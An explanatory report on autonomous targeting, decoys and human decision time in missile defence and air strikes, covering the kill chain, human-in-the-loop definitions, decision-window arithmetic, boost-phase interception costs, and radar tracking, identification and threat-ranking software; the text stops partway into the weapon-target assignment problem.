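# Autonomous targeting and decoys in missile defence and air strikes: what AI speeds up and where human decision time sets the limit

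## The steps of an engagement and the places where a person can intervene

Autonomous targeting is the use of software to find, identify and attack military targets with little or no human action. Air defence crews rely on it against incoming missiles and drones, which they try to hit with interceptors. An interceptor is a missile, drone or projectile that destroys the incoming weapon before it lands. Air forces use related software to pick out ground targets and prepare strikes on them. Opponents respond with decoys, which imitate real weapons or targets and often cost less than the munitions used against them.

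An engagement is the process of using a weapon against one target, from detecting it to checking the result. The US military divides it into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. The wording goes back to an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would soon be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. The line became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

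### One missile and one air strike through the chain

The Air Force wrote its version of the kill chain for attacks, but *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, from the military study-guide publisher The Lightning Press, applies the same six steps to defence against drones. The steps apply equally well to defence against missiles.

The chain starts when a radar picks up a new echo. No person approves a detection, but people chose beforehand where the radar would look and how strong an echo had to be to count. Software then fixes the object by comparing its speed, height, heading and radar signature with stored profiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of craft it is, then, if possible, what its operators intend. An operator can overrule the software's label,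 but an uncorrected error carries into every later step.

Meanwhile the software combines successive radar readings into a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. It projects the track forward to predict where the object will come down. If the radar loses the object, the crew has to fix its position again, and may first have to find it again.

In the target step, the software works out which interceptors could reach the missile and proposes a launcher. A person can approve or refuse the proposal, and a crew may well refuse if the missile is heading for an empty field, since that saves an interceptor. The launch follows, either on a person's order or automatically with a person watching who can stop it. Once firing has begun, a crew can stop a gun in the middle of a burst and order some interceptors to destroy themselves in flight, but it cannot stop others.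 Sensors then show whether the missile is still coming, and the defenders fire again if there is time.

A planned air strike goes through the same steps over several days. Suppose analysts are watching a building that will become a target only when an important person, group or piece of equipment arrives, as in one of the Air Force's examples. Finding and fixing it means collecting intelligence, establishing what goes on inside and determining its exact coordinates. Machines can do much of the sorting of this intelligence, but people set the priorities and decide whether to nominate the building as a target. Tracking it means that someone keeps checking that its use hasn't changed.

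People have the most chances to say no at the target step. Staff check the building against a no-strike list and a list of restricted targets, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, apply the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire), and choose a suitable weapon. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, approves the missions, and certain sensitive targets need approval from a higher authority. Approved missions go into the air tasking order, which covers a day of flying and usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Five of these orders are normally in progress at once, at stages ranging from initial planning to assessment of the results.

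After approval, authority to engage normally passes to the people operating the weapon. An aircrew sent to bomb a building can release the bomb without asking again if it follows its instructions, and it can hold fire if something looks wrong. Unless the bomb has a data link, release is the last point at which a person can intervene. Assessment follows once sensors have collected images of the result, which may be well after the next day's planning.

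People have many more chances to intervene in an air strike than in missile defence, but those chances are divided among different people and most come early. An officer who approves a building as a target on Monday relies on what the analysts know that day, although the bomb may not fall until Thursday.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases sum up where the person stands:

- Human in the loop: the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement. Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones of this kind in June 2026. According to the magazine Outlook India, the operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor can then do the rest.
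- Human on the loop: the weapon fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Close-in guns, a warship's last defence against missiles, can run this way.
- Human out of the loop: after activation nobody can approve or stop the individual engagement. A mine is the oldest case.

Of these phrases, "in the loop" misleads people most. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, equates it with what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, which include "fire and forget" missiles. Such a missile counts because a person picked the target, even though nobody may be able to call it back. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the policy's 2023 revision, noted that the Pentagon's policy didn't use the phrase "human in the loop" at all.

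All three labels describe a setting that the crew can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, makes this point about close-in guns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), where it says that some existing weapons are autonomous outright and others only have autonomous modes. For example, a ship's gun might have a manual mode, in which a sailor approves each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the sailor can only interrupt. If the sailor leaves the gun in automatic and walks away from the console, the sailor is out of the loop, even though the gun and its software are the same.

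Some cases are hard to fit under any of the three labels. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Outlook India, found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that software on board then appeared to select the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The evidence is wreckage, including a small Nvidia computer, and the judgement of Ukrainian officers and outside specialists; Russia has not publicly confirmed it. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software only refined the aim, but if it was the tanks, no person chose it. The label therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the target, and there is no agreed rule for that.

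### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised target profile, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

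This includes supervised weapons as well as unsupervised ones, because a person who can interrupt an attack has still not chosen its target. The Pentagon has included both since its first policy on the subject in 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the updated definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless equates the Pentagon's term with "out of the loop" alone. That specialists read the same directive differently makes it plausible that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Governments are still working on it too. In November 2026 they agreed to two more years of talks in Geneva, as News' *Why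 is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports.

Software that only navigates falls outside the ICRC's definition. A drone may find its own way past radio jamming, but if an operator chose what it will hit, a person made the selection. The same is true of a missile that locks on to a target someone has already designated. Programs that sort intelligence or recommend targets also fall outside the definition because they apply no force. A person reads the output and decides whether to order an attack. The Israeli military describes its own data-processing tools this way, saying that analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

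CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* disputes that last exclusion. It argues that the AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, should count as a weapon system in its own right. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) gives a reason to take this view seriously. It argues that as software does more of the ranking and filtering, the person moves from decision-maker to supervisor, with less time to think and a choice that the software has already narrowed. The paper doesn't measure this change in behaviour, so it can't show how large the effect is.

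The ICRC's distinction still establishes whether a person or a sensor reading triggers the weapon, but it is a poor guide to how much the person contributed. If an officer approves every entry on a list of targets ranked by software, the officer is in the loop and the software is not an autonomous weapon, but the officer may have added very little.

### Written rules and learned ones

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. According to an ICRC text reposted by the website Derechos, air defences with autonomous modes generally run simple, rule-based software. Engineers write the rules by hand, roughly in this form: if the object is faster than a certain speed, is closing on the ship and gives no friendly reply, treat it as a threat and fire when it comes within range. Navies have used this kind of automation since the first automatic ship guns, so a gun firing faster than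 a sailor could is not in itself evidence of what AI adds.

In machine learning, engineers instead give a program many examples, such as thousands of labelled photographs of tanks and trucks, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The rule for recognising a tank comes from the data rather than from a written description, and it is stored in millions of numbers that no one can read like a checklist.

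The choice between hand-written rules and learned recognition depends on whether anyone could write the rule. Hand-written rules often work well for a missile diving at a ship, because a few measurable quantities distinguish it. They fail on a vehicle under a camouflage net, seen from an odd angle in bad light, so learned recognition is more useful there. But engineers find its mistakes harder to predict. They can trace a rule-based failure to a line that was wrong or missing, while a learned system may fail because the battlefield differs from the training pictures in a way nobody noticed.

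The ICRC worries most about systems that keep learning after activation, because their users can't understand or predict what the weapon will do. A program can also finish learning before it is deployed, so engineers can at least test the version that soldiers will use. US policy requires the military to retest a system if learning changes how it operates.

### Physical and chosen deadlines

A right to approve or cancel an engagement is useful only if a person has enough time to use it, and time runs short for two different reasons.

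A physical deadline comes from the speed and range of the incoming weapon. Divide the missile's remaining distance by its speed and the result is the time until it lands. Detection, tracking and the interceptor's own flight all use up part of that, and a person gets what remains. Defenders can gain time by detecting the missile earlier, but no order will slow it down. The US Department of Defense had this situation in mind in its 2012 policy, which allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", though never by selecting people as targets. (A saturation attack sends so many weapons at once that the defenders can't deal with each in turn.)

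A chosen deadline comes from an order, a plan or a desired pace of attack. The air tasking order is an example. Air Force doctrine lets commanders decide the length of its cycle and allows a low-priority target to slip to a later day's order. The doctrine also attributes the cycle's length to time and distance, and aircraft, crews and bombs do take a while to get into position. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. An air force planning a strike could do that if it accepted fewer attacks per day, but a ship's crew with a missile on the way could not.

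The Air Force handles fleeting targets that turn up too late for the day's plan through what it calls dynamic targeting. This follows the same six steps, but some run in parallel and the whole process sometimes takes only minutes. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings of one such strike. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, Saddam Hussein was supposedly in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course to attack at 2:48 and had struck the site by 3 p.m., so most of the hour passed before the bomber turned. US forces captured Hussein alive that December. A faster process would have hit the site sooner, but he still might not have been there.

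No enemy weapon was in the air that afternoon, so the deadline was a choice. Hussein might have slipped away, which was a reason to hurry, but somebody had to judge that losing him was worse than bombing on an unconfirmed sighting. According to the doctrine, planners in a hurry give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, may have to use a bomb that doesn't suit the target, and send crews in with less protection against air defences.

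Both kinds of deadline can also apply to the same strike. If the fleeting target is a launcher about to fire, the strike has a physical deadline too, because delay means facing the missile. A rough test is to ask what would happen if the person deciding took ten minutes longer. In the tasking-order case, the strike is usually postponed or the opportunity is lost.

### The wars behind the evidence

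Most of the recent evidence on how these systems perform comes from four wars, and much of it comes from the armies fighting them. A News cautions that public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

- Ukraine, since February 2022. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.
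- Gaza, since October 2023.
- Israel and Iran, June 2025.
- The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

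## How many seconds a defender has to decide

Simple arithmetic gives the decision window, the longest time a person can spend approving a shot at an incoming missile.

### The window for a first shot

If a missile flies straight at a ship whose radar and launcher are side by side, the radar first detects it at range Rd, and the crew must stop it by the time it reaches a closer range, Rk. At speed vt, the missile covers the distance between them in (Rd − Rk)/vt seconds, and everything the defenders do has to fit into that time.

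Part of the time goes whatever the crew decides. The software needs some seconds, s, to turn the first radar echoes into a track accurate enough to fire on. The interceptor, at an average speed vi, needs Rk/vi seconds to reach the meeting point. The decision window W is the rest:

W = (Rd − Rk)/vt − Rk/vi − s

If W comes out negative, the crew can't stop the missile at Rk even by firing the moment the track is ready.

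For a missile skimming the sea, the Earth's curvature usually sets the detection range, Rd. A radar h1 metres above the water has a clear line to an object at h2 metres out to about 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2) kilometres. The constant is derived from the geometry of the horizon, with the Earth's radius enlarged by a third because air bends radar waves slightly downwards. A radar at 20 m can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 27.6 km away, and a more powerful transmitter won't extend that range.

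The round numbers in this example describe no particular ship. The crew must stop the missile 5 km out, the interceptor averages 0.9 km/s and the software needs 8 seconds to form a track. A missile at 0.3 km/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 75 seconds to fly from 27.6 km to 5 km. Subtracting 8 seconds for the software and 5.6 for the interceptor's flight leaves the crew about 62 seconds to decide. A missile at 0.9 km/s covers the same distance in 25 seconds, which leaves about 12. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to about a fifth because the software and the interceptor take as long as before.

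Changing one value at a time shows where seconds can be found against the missile flying at 0.9 km/s:

| Change | Decision window |
|---|---|
| None | 12 s |
| Software forms a track in 2 s instead of 8 s | 18 s |
| Interceptor flies twice as fast | 14 s |
| Radar sits on an aircraft at 3,000 m | 242 s |
| Crew must stop the missile at 10 km instead of 5 km | 0.5 s |

Better tracking software can save at most the 8 seconds that tracking now takes. Putting the radar on an aircraft gains four minutes, but only if the aircraft can pick out the missile against the waves at over 200 km and send the ship a track good enough to fire on, both of which are difficult.

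These figures assume one attempt. If the crew wants time to fire, spend 3 seconds checking whether the interceptor hit, and fire again, the first interceptor has to meet the 0.3 km/s missile at about 7.6 km, which cuts the window from 62 seconds to about 50. Against the 0.9 km/s missile, the first interceptor has to meet it at 12.7 km and the window is minus 5 seconds, so even a fully automatic ship couldn't make two attempts in succession. It would have to fire two interceptors together at the start, which would use up its stock faster.

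Real windows are often shorter than the formula gives. A missile may weave, or a small one may not show up on the radar until it is well inside the horizon. But a crew that expects an attack can start judging a contact while the software is still refining the track.

### When many targets arrive together

Drones look much easier to stop. If a drone flies at 50 m/s (180 km/h), the radar detects it at 20 km, and the crew must stop it by 2 km, the crew has a window of about 350 seconds with the same interceptor and software.

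Suppose that 100 such drones arrive together and each needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention. One operator can check 23 drones in the window and four can check 92, so the base needs at least five. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the operators divide the drones perfectly and never check one twice.

The result depends heavily on the 15 seconds per drone. At 5 seconds, two operators would be enough. Spacing also matters. If the same 100 drones arrived evenly over 25 minutes, a single operator could just keep up, so an attacker has good reason to bunch them. A defender can respond by having an operator approve drones in groups of ten, which cuts the work to 150 seconds, but it is then doubtful whether the operator has approved each engagement, as "human in the loop" requires.

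Launchers can run short in the same way. If each drone ties up a launcher for 20 seconds, one launcher can engage 17 drones in the time available, so the base needs six launchers. A base with only three couldn't engage about half the drones, even if software replaced all its operators.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US military's joint missile defence command, wants software that identifies a threat and selects the interceptor by itself. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he says in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He expects swarms to grow large enough to overwhelm current defences, and the arithmetic above supports him if operators are the scarcest resource. But he told the same audience that more sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than autonomy. Sensors give operators longer to decide and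 extra people share the work, so both also ease the shortage of operator time.

### Flight time and warning time

A defender's warning time starts when it detects the weapon, so it can be much shorter than the weapon's flight time. A drone launched from 1,000 km away flies for more than five hours, but a base whose radar picks it up at 20 km has less than seven minutes before it arrives.

By contrast, satellites can detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) within a minute of launch by the bright flame of its motors, so the defender has warning for nearly the whole flight. A North Korean missile would take about 40 minutes to cover the 11,000 km to Boston, according to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

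Ignoring air resistance, a shorter-range rocket or ballistic missile fired for its greatest range R takes about √(2R/g) seconds to land, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The table uses this formula for the rocket and the shorter-range ballistic missiles, and adds most of a minute at 1,500 km for the Earth's curvature. Real flight times will differ somewhat from the calculated ones.

| Weapon | Whole flight | Warning before impact | What binds first | Basis |
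|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, 10 km | 45 s | Under 45 s | Human time; launchers in a salvo | Calculated |
| Drone, 1,000 km at 50 m/s | 5.6 hours | 400 s from 20 km | Detection range for one; operators or launchers for a swarm | Calculated |
| Cruise missile, 1,000 km at 0.3 km/s | 56 min | 92 s from the radar horizon | Detection range | Calculated |
| Supersonic cruise missile, 300 km at 0.9 km/s | 5.6 min | 31 s from the radar horizon | Detection range, then human time | Calculated |
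| Short-range ballistic missile, 300 km | 4 min | Most of the flight, with satellite warning | Interceptor speed | Calculated |
| Medium-range ballistic missile, 1,500 km | 10 min | Most of the flight, with satellite warning | Interceptor speed; launchers in a salvo | Calculated |
| Hypersonic glider, 1,500 km at 2 km/s | 12.5 min | 7 min from the radar horizon | Interceptor speed | Calculated |
| ICBM, North Korea to Boston | 40 min | Over 39 min | Depends on the phase of flight | American Physical Society |

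The rocket is the clearest case of a person running out of time. If the radar needs 5 seconds to detect it, the software 8 to track it and the interceptor 5 to reach it, and the crew wants to hit it 5 seconds before it lands, about 22 seconds remain for the operator to decide. An operator who needs 15 seconds per target can handle only one rocket in that time.

Cruise missiles are a problem mainly because they appear so late, but identifying them can use up the little time left. *National Cruise Missile Defense*, a study by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), considers how to protect American territory, where civilian aircraft are always flying. Defenders would have to identify a target positively before firing, and CBO warns, in a passage that ExecutiveGov quotes, that any delay in doing so would seriously weaken the defence. Spending a minute ruling out a light aircraft would use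 nearly all of the 62-second window in the earlier example. CBO adds that even advanced battle-management software might have difficulty responding in time.

Crews facing ballistic missiles often have to wait for the missile to come within reach. They may learn of the launch minutes earlier and can use that time to decide. A faster interceptor could meet the missile further out and protect a larger area, but more time to decide wouldn't do either or make the interceptors more accurate. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* notes that in the recent Middle East war, even firing several advanced interceptors at each medium-range missile didn't guarantee a hit.

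A hypersonic glider flies at more than five times the speed of sound but much lower than a ballistic missile. If it flies at a height of 40 km, a ground radar can first detect it about 840 km away, when it comes over the horizon. The glider can also turn after the interceptor has launched, which moves the intercept point, so the interceptor needs extra speed. The defenders may have several minutes to decide and still lack an interceptor that can catch it.

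An ICBM's flight has three phases, which give a defender very different amounts of time. In the boost phase, its motors burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes on the way from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute, so interceptors have to be very close to whatever they protect, and their speed is the first limit on the defence. People have by far the most time to decide during midcourse, but the hard part then is telling the warhead from the decoys travelling with it.

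### Stopping a missile while its motor burns

Hitting an ICBM during boost would avoid much of that problem, because the exhaust is easy to track and the missile hasn't yet released its warheads and most of its decoys. The idea has attracted the United States for decades, but physicists have long been sceptical. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) reported that the American Physical Society's first big study found none of the concepts it examined would be viable for the foreseeable future.

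Satellites may not detect a missile's exhaust until the missile has climbed above the clouds, at about 7 km. A liquid-fuel ICBM takes about 45 seconds to reach that height and a solid-fuel one about 30. The American Physical Society allows another 20 seconds to estimate the trajectory of a liquid-fuel missile and 15 seconds for a solid-fuel one. The earliest useful shot therefore comes 65 seconds after a liquid-fuel launch or 45 seconds after a solid-fuel one, and these figures include no time for a human decision.

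The society uses "decision time" to mean any time added after that first estimate. A person could use it to check whether the object is an ICBM, some other missile or a trick, to resolve doubts about the defence's own equipment, and to predict the object's flight path more accurately. These checks are sensible, but each second spent on them leaves the interceptor one second less to fly.

The society models two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170. To protect Boston from the Hwasong-18, an interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch, which leaves the interceptor 100 seconds of flight. For the inland launch site in the study, no safe position for ships, aircraft or drones is close enough, even with interceptors that reach 5 km/s and fire automatically, without waiting for a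 human decision.

Los Angeles is slightly easier to defend. If North Korean air defences reached no more than 100 km offshore, interceptors could arrive in time only from a very small area. Allowing 30 seconds for a human decision would eliminate that area.

Putting the interceptors in orbit gets around the geography, but satellites keep moving and most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Breaking Defense (2026) calls this the "absentee ratio" problem. The defender has to buy enough satellites for one to be within reach whenever an enemy chooses to launch. This makes it possible to put a price on 30 seconds of human thought, using the society's estimates of how many interceptors would have to be in orbit:

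| Attack | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The pause reduces the area an interceptor can cover far more against solid-fuel missiles, because there is less time to reach them. The society takes 165 seconds as the last moment for an intercept in this case, so an interceptor fired automatically at 45 seconds has 120 seconds to fly, and a pause removes a quarter of that. The area covered is proportional to the square of the interceptor's reach, so losing a quarter of the reach cuts the area by about 44%. The loss is greater in practice, partly because the interceptor spends its first 40 seconds or so accelerating.

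These numbers are favourable to the defence because they leave out interceptor failures, countermeasures, and the protection of Alaska and the northernmost cities of the mainland. *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), by Lamb, the physicist who chaired the society's studies, estimates that defending the whole continental United States would take 4,000 interceptors against one solid-fuel ICBM and 40,000 against ten, again with 30 seconds to assess the launch.

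The plans for Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, include interceptors of this kind. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate is much lower than Lamb's. The office calculated that 7,800 satellites could destroy ten ICBMs during boost and would cost $720 billion over two decades (DefenseScoop, 2026).

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, suggest a reason for part of the gap. They modelled constellations with 15, 30 and 45 seconds between the enemy's launch and the interceptor's, a delay that covers detection and any decision. For a missile with a very short burn of 100 seconds, each extra 15 seconds roughly doubled the number of interceptors needed. The budget office doesn't state the delay it assumed, but their modelling suggests it was about 15 seconds. The physicists expect clouds to hide even a solid-fuel missile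 for its first 30 seconds. Launching an interceptor within about 15 would therefore require a breakthrough in sensors, as well as highly automated command, and Stein and colleagues conclude that it would leave people practically no time to decide.

Political leaders would therefore have to authorise firing before the launch, deciding which launch areas and flight paths justify an automatic shot and at what level of alert. They would also have to accept beforehand that a warhead might land somewhere else, because no one could weigh that risk in the seconds available. An interceptor can stop the missile and leave the warhead intact, in which case a nuclear weapon aimed at the United States could come down in China, Russia or Canada, or on a different part of the United States.

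A command link might let a person call off an interceptor during its flight, which can last up to two minutes against a solid-fuel missile and more than three and a half against a liquid-fuel one. This would put someone on the loop, but each false alarm would still use up an interceptor and leave a gap in the constellation. Stein and colleagues think a 15-second system could mistakenly fire at peaceful space launches or research rockets. They also suggest that China could use up interceptors by launching cheap rockets built to look like ICBMs.

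The American Physical Society says machine learning and better sensors might speed up both the trajectory estimate and the decision to fire, but nobody has yet quantified the gain. As long as clouds hide the missile for 30 seconds, faster analysis can save at most the 15 seconds that the estimate takes for a solid-fuel missile. A 30-second human decision would need another 15 seconds, which would have to come from better satellites or more interceptors.

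The US Space Force has awarded prototype contracts to 12 firms, with flight demonstrations due in 2027. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has told Congress that he won't build the boost-phase layer if it proves unaffordable. That gives designers a financial reason to remove the pause for a human decision, since doing so could eliminate the need for thousands of satellites.

### Whether the person is always the limit

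An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims that as long as a person handles the "decide" step, the whole cycle runs at human speed, however fast the software becomes. Most of its evidence comes from computer security. According to a tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a day in 2026. Human review may well be the slowest step when software can do everything else in moments. The author is more cautious about weapons and limits the argument to particular kinds of decision.

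Missile defence is different because software cannot remove the time that missiles and interceptors take to fly. One way to test the claim is to compare how far from the ship the interceptor can meet the missile with and without a human decision. With the values used earlier, an automatic system could stop a missile flying at 0.9 km/s about 10.2 km away. A 10-second human pause would reduce this to 5.7 km, a loss of nearly half. Against a missile at 0.3 km/s, the same pause reduces the distance from 18.9 km to 16.7 km, a loss a crew might readily accept in exchange for checking what it is shooting at.

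The claim that human decision time sets the limit is about right for supersonic missiles that appear at the horizon, for rockets fired from a few kilometres away, and for an orbital defence against solid-fuel ICBMs. It can also be right for a drone swarm, but the defender can add operators there, and launchers may run out first. It is wrong for an ICBM in midcourse, because a crew could deliberate for ten minutes and still not know which object was the warhead.

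## From radar track to automatic launch

In the earlier ship example, the software took 8 seconds to turn radar echoes into a track, and the crew then had between 12 and 62 seconds to decide. Very little of this time goes to computing. The software is mostly waiting for more radar readings, and the crew spends most of its time checking what the software proposes. How much checking is sensible depends on how each step can go wrong.

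### Detection

A radar sends out pulses and measures the energy that returns from each small cell of sky. It measures some energy in every cell, because the receiver produces noise and because rain, waves and hills reflect the beam. The software lists a detection wherever the energy exceeds a threshold, along with its range, direction and often its speed towards or away from the radar.

Raising a radar's detection threshold reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more weak echoes. In the simplest model, noise alone exceeds a threshold of T times its average level with probability e^(−T). A radar that examines a million cells per sweep will produce about one false detection per sweep if T is 13.8, and one every hundred sweeps if T is 18.4. The higher threshold requires an echo a third stronger. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so the radar would first detect the same object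 about 7% closer.

Many radars automatically adjust their detection threshold by measuring the noise in neighbouring cells. This can hide a target that flies in front of a hillside or close to another target. Engineers also used to filter out slow objects such as birds and swaying trees, but those filters remove small drones too.

### Joining detections into a track

The tracking software has to decide which detections belong to the same object. It predicts where each known object should be at the next sweep and looks for a detection nearby. It then corrects the prediction, usually with some version of a method that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960:

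new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P/(P + R)

P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the prediction puts a missile 10,000 m away, give or take 30 m, and the radar measures 10,060 m, give or take 60 m. K is 900/(900 + 3,600), or 0.2, so the software moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward the measurement, to 10,012 m. The typical error of the new estimate is about 27 m, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement.

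The tracking software outputs a position, a velocity and a measure of how uncertain both are. To avoid mistaking noise for a target, it usually waits for several detections before it confirms a track, for example three in five sweeps. A radar that sweeps every 2 seconds needs at least 4 seconds to collect three detections, however fast the computer is.

Tracks often go wrong when objects fly close together. If two aircraft cross paths, the software may swap their tracks, so a label correctly given to one ends up on the other. A missile that turns sharply may leave the area where the software expected it. The software then drops the track and starts a new one, and the crew loses several seconds and the information it had gathered about the object.

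### Combining several sensors

Different sensors are good at different measurements. A radar might measure range well but have a direction error of half a degree, which is about 175 m at 20 km. An infrared camera with an error of a hundredth of a degree would be only 3.5 m out at that distance, but it doesn't measure range. Fusion software can combine the radar's range with the camera's direction.

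This works only if the sensors are correctly aligned and their clocks are synchronised. A radar set up half a degree off true north will put the aircraft 175 m from where a correctly aligned radar puts it, and the crew may see two aircraft on the screen. If the clocks are a tenth of a second apart, a missile flying at 0.9 km/s appears in two places 90 m apart. Soldiers still check some of this by hand. Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reports that Frank Lozano, the general in charge of buying the US Army's missile defences, told the French firm Safran he wanted people to no longer have to verify that equipment is synchronised with satellite time.

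The Army's main fusion project is the Integrated Battle Command System, or IBCS. Before it, Patriot batteries, the higher-reaching THAAD missile defences and short-range units each had their own radar picture, firing software and command post. *IBCS at the Crossroads* (Laird, 2026) calls the gaps between them "mortal vulnerabilities" when threats came from several directions at once. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) describes the new system's principle as "any sensor, best weapon". A launcher could, for example, fire using a track from another unit's radar. If that radar is well forward, the defender detects the missile earlier, which can gain far more time than faster software.

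Getting the equipment to exchange data has been harder than the principle suggests. In CSIS's *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026), a transcript of a July 2026 event, Lozano said that systems their makers called interoperable had failed to work together after reaching units in Europe and the Middle East. Soldiers waited while his engineers rewrote code so that one system could use another's data. The Army responded with Operation Jailbreak, in which it made companies share their interfaces and graded which systems could pass data to which. It now has a permanent laboratory for this work in Alabama. Lozano sends companies there, including those selling AI fire control, and discusses their products only after they have connected them.

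### Identification

A radar track shows an object's position and movement but not who owns it. The most direct check is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defender transmits a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back the correct reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. No reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an expired code, and civilian aircraft don't carry the military codes.

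The software therefore applies hand-written rules to whatever else it can measure. A simplified set might run like this:

- If the object gives a valid military reply, label it friendly.
- If it flies along an approved corridor at an airliner's speed and altitude and gives a civilian code, label it neutral.
- If it follows a ballistic arc that began in enemy territory, label it a ballistic missile.
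- If it gives no reply, came from enemy territory and is outside every corridor, label it a suspected enemy.

These rules fail when a harmless object produces the same measurements as a dangerous one. A friendly jet with a broken transponder, descending fast outside its corridor because it is short of fuel, may fit the description of an attacker. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly because the aircraft were misidentified. The rules can also make the reverse error, such as labelling a slow attack drone a light aircraft. Telling real weapons from decoys is harder still, because the attacker has deliberately made their measurements match.

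Even a low error rate matters where civilian traffic is heavy. If 5,000 civilian aircraft are in the air and the rules wrongly flag one in a thousand as hostile, five are misidentified at any given moment. A warship in an empty stretch of ocean doesn't have this problem, so its captain can reasonably allow more automatic firing.

### Ranking the threats

The software next ranks the hostile tracks by how soon they will arrive and what they are likely to hit. This requires commanders to list the places to protect and assign each a value beforehand.

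Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, uses the ranking to decide which rockets to leave alone. An unguided rocket can't change course once its motor stops, so a few seconds of tracking are enough to estimate where it will land. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket at height h, climbing at speed vz and moving horizontally at speed vx, will land after

t = (vz + √(vz² + 2gh))/g

seconds, at a distance of vx × t. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and vz is negative if the rocket is already falling. The real software has to allow for drag and wind as well. It then compares the landing point with a map of protected areas, and if the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery saves its interceptor.

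Predicting where a rocket will land requires an accurate track. A rocket's range is proportional to the square of its speed, so for one fired 10 km, a 1% error in speed moves the predicted landing point by about 200 m, which could put it in a field instead of a street. Tracking the rocket for longer reduces the error but leaves less time to intercept it. Planners can also allow for the error by adding a margin around the protected areas.

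The Israeli military's figures for eight days of fighting in November 2012 give an idea of the saving. It counted 1,506 rockets, of which 152 failed at launch, 875 fell in open areas, 58 hit built-up areas and 421 were intercepted by Iron Dome. Engaging every rocket that flew would have meant 1,354 engagements rather than 479 (the 421 interceptions plus the 58 hits), nearly three times as many. The real saving was probably smaller, because some of the 875 are likely to have fallen beyond any battery's reach. Outside analysts have also disputed the number of successful interceptions.

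The method does not work against a weapon that can steer. A drone heading for a field may turn towards a power station a minute later, so software can only estimate which places the drone could still reach.

### Assigning weapons

The defender now has a list of threats and a limited stock of interceptors. Mathematicians call the choice of what to fire at what the weapon-target assignment problem. The standard version minimises the expected damage:

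minimise Σi Vi × Πj (1 − pij)^xij

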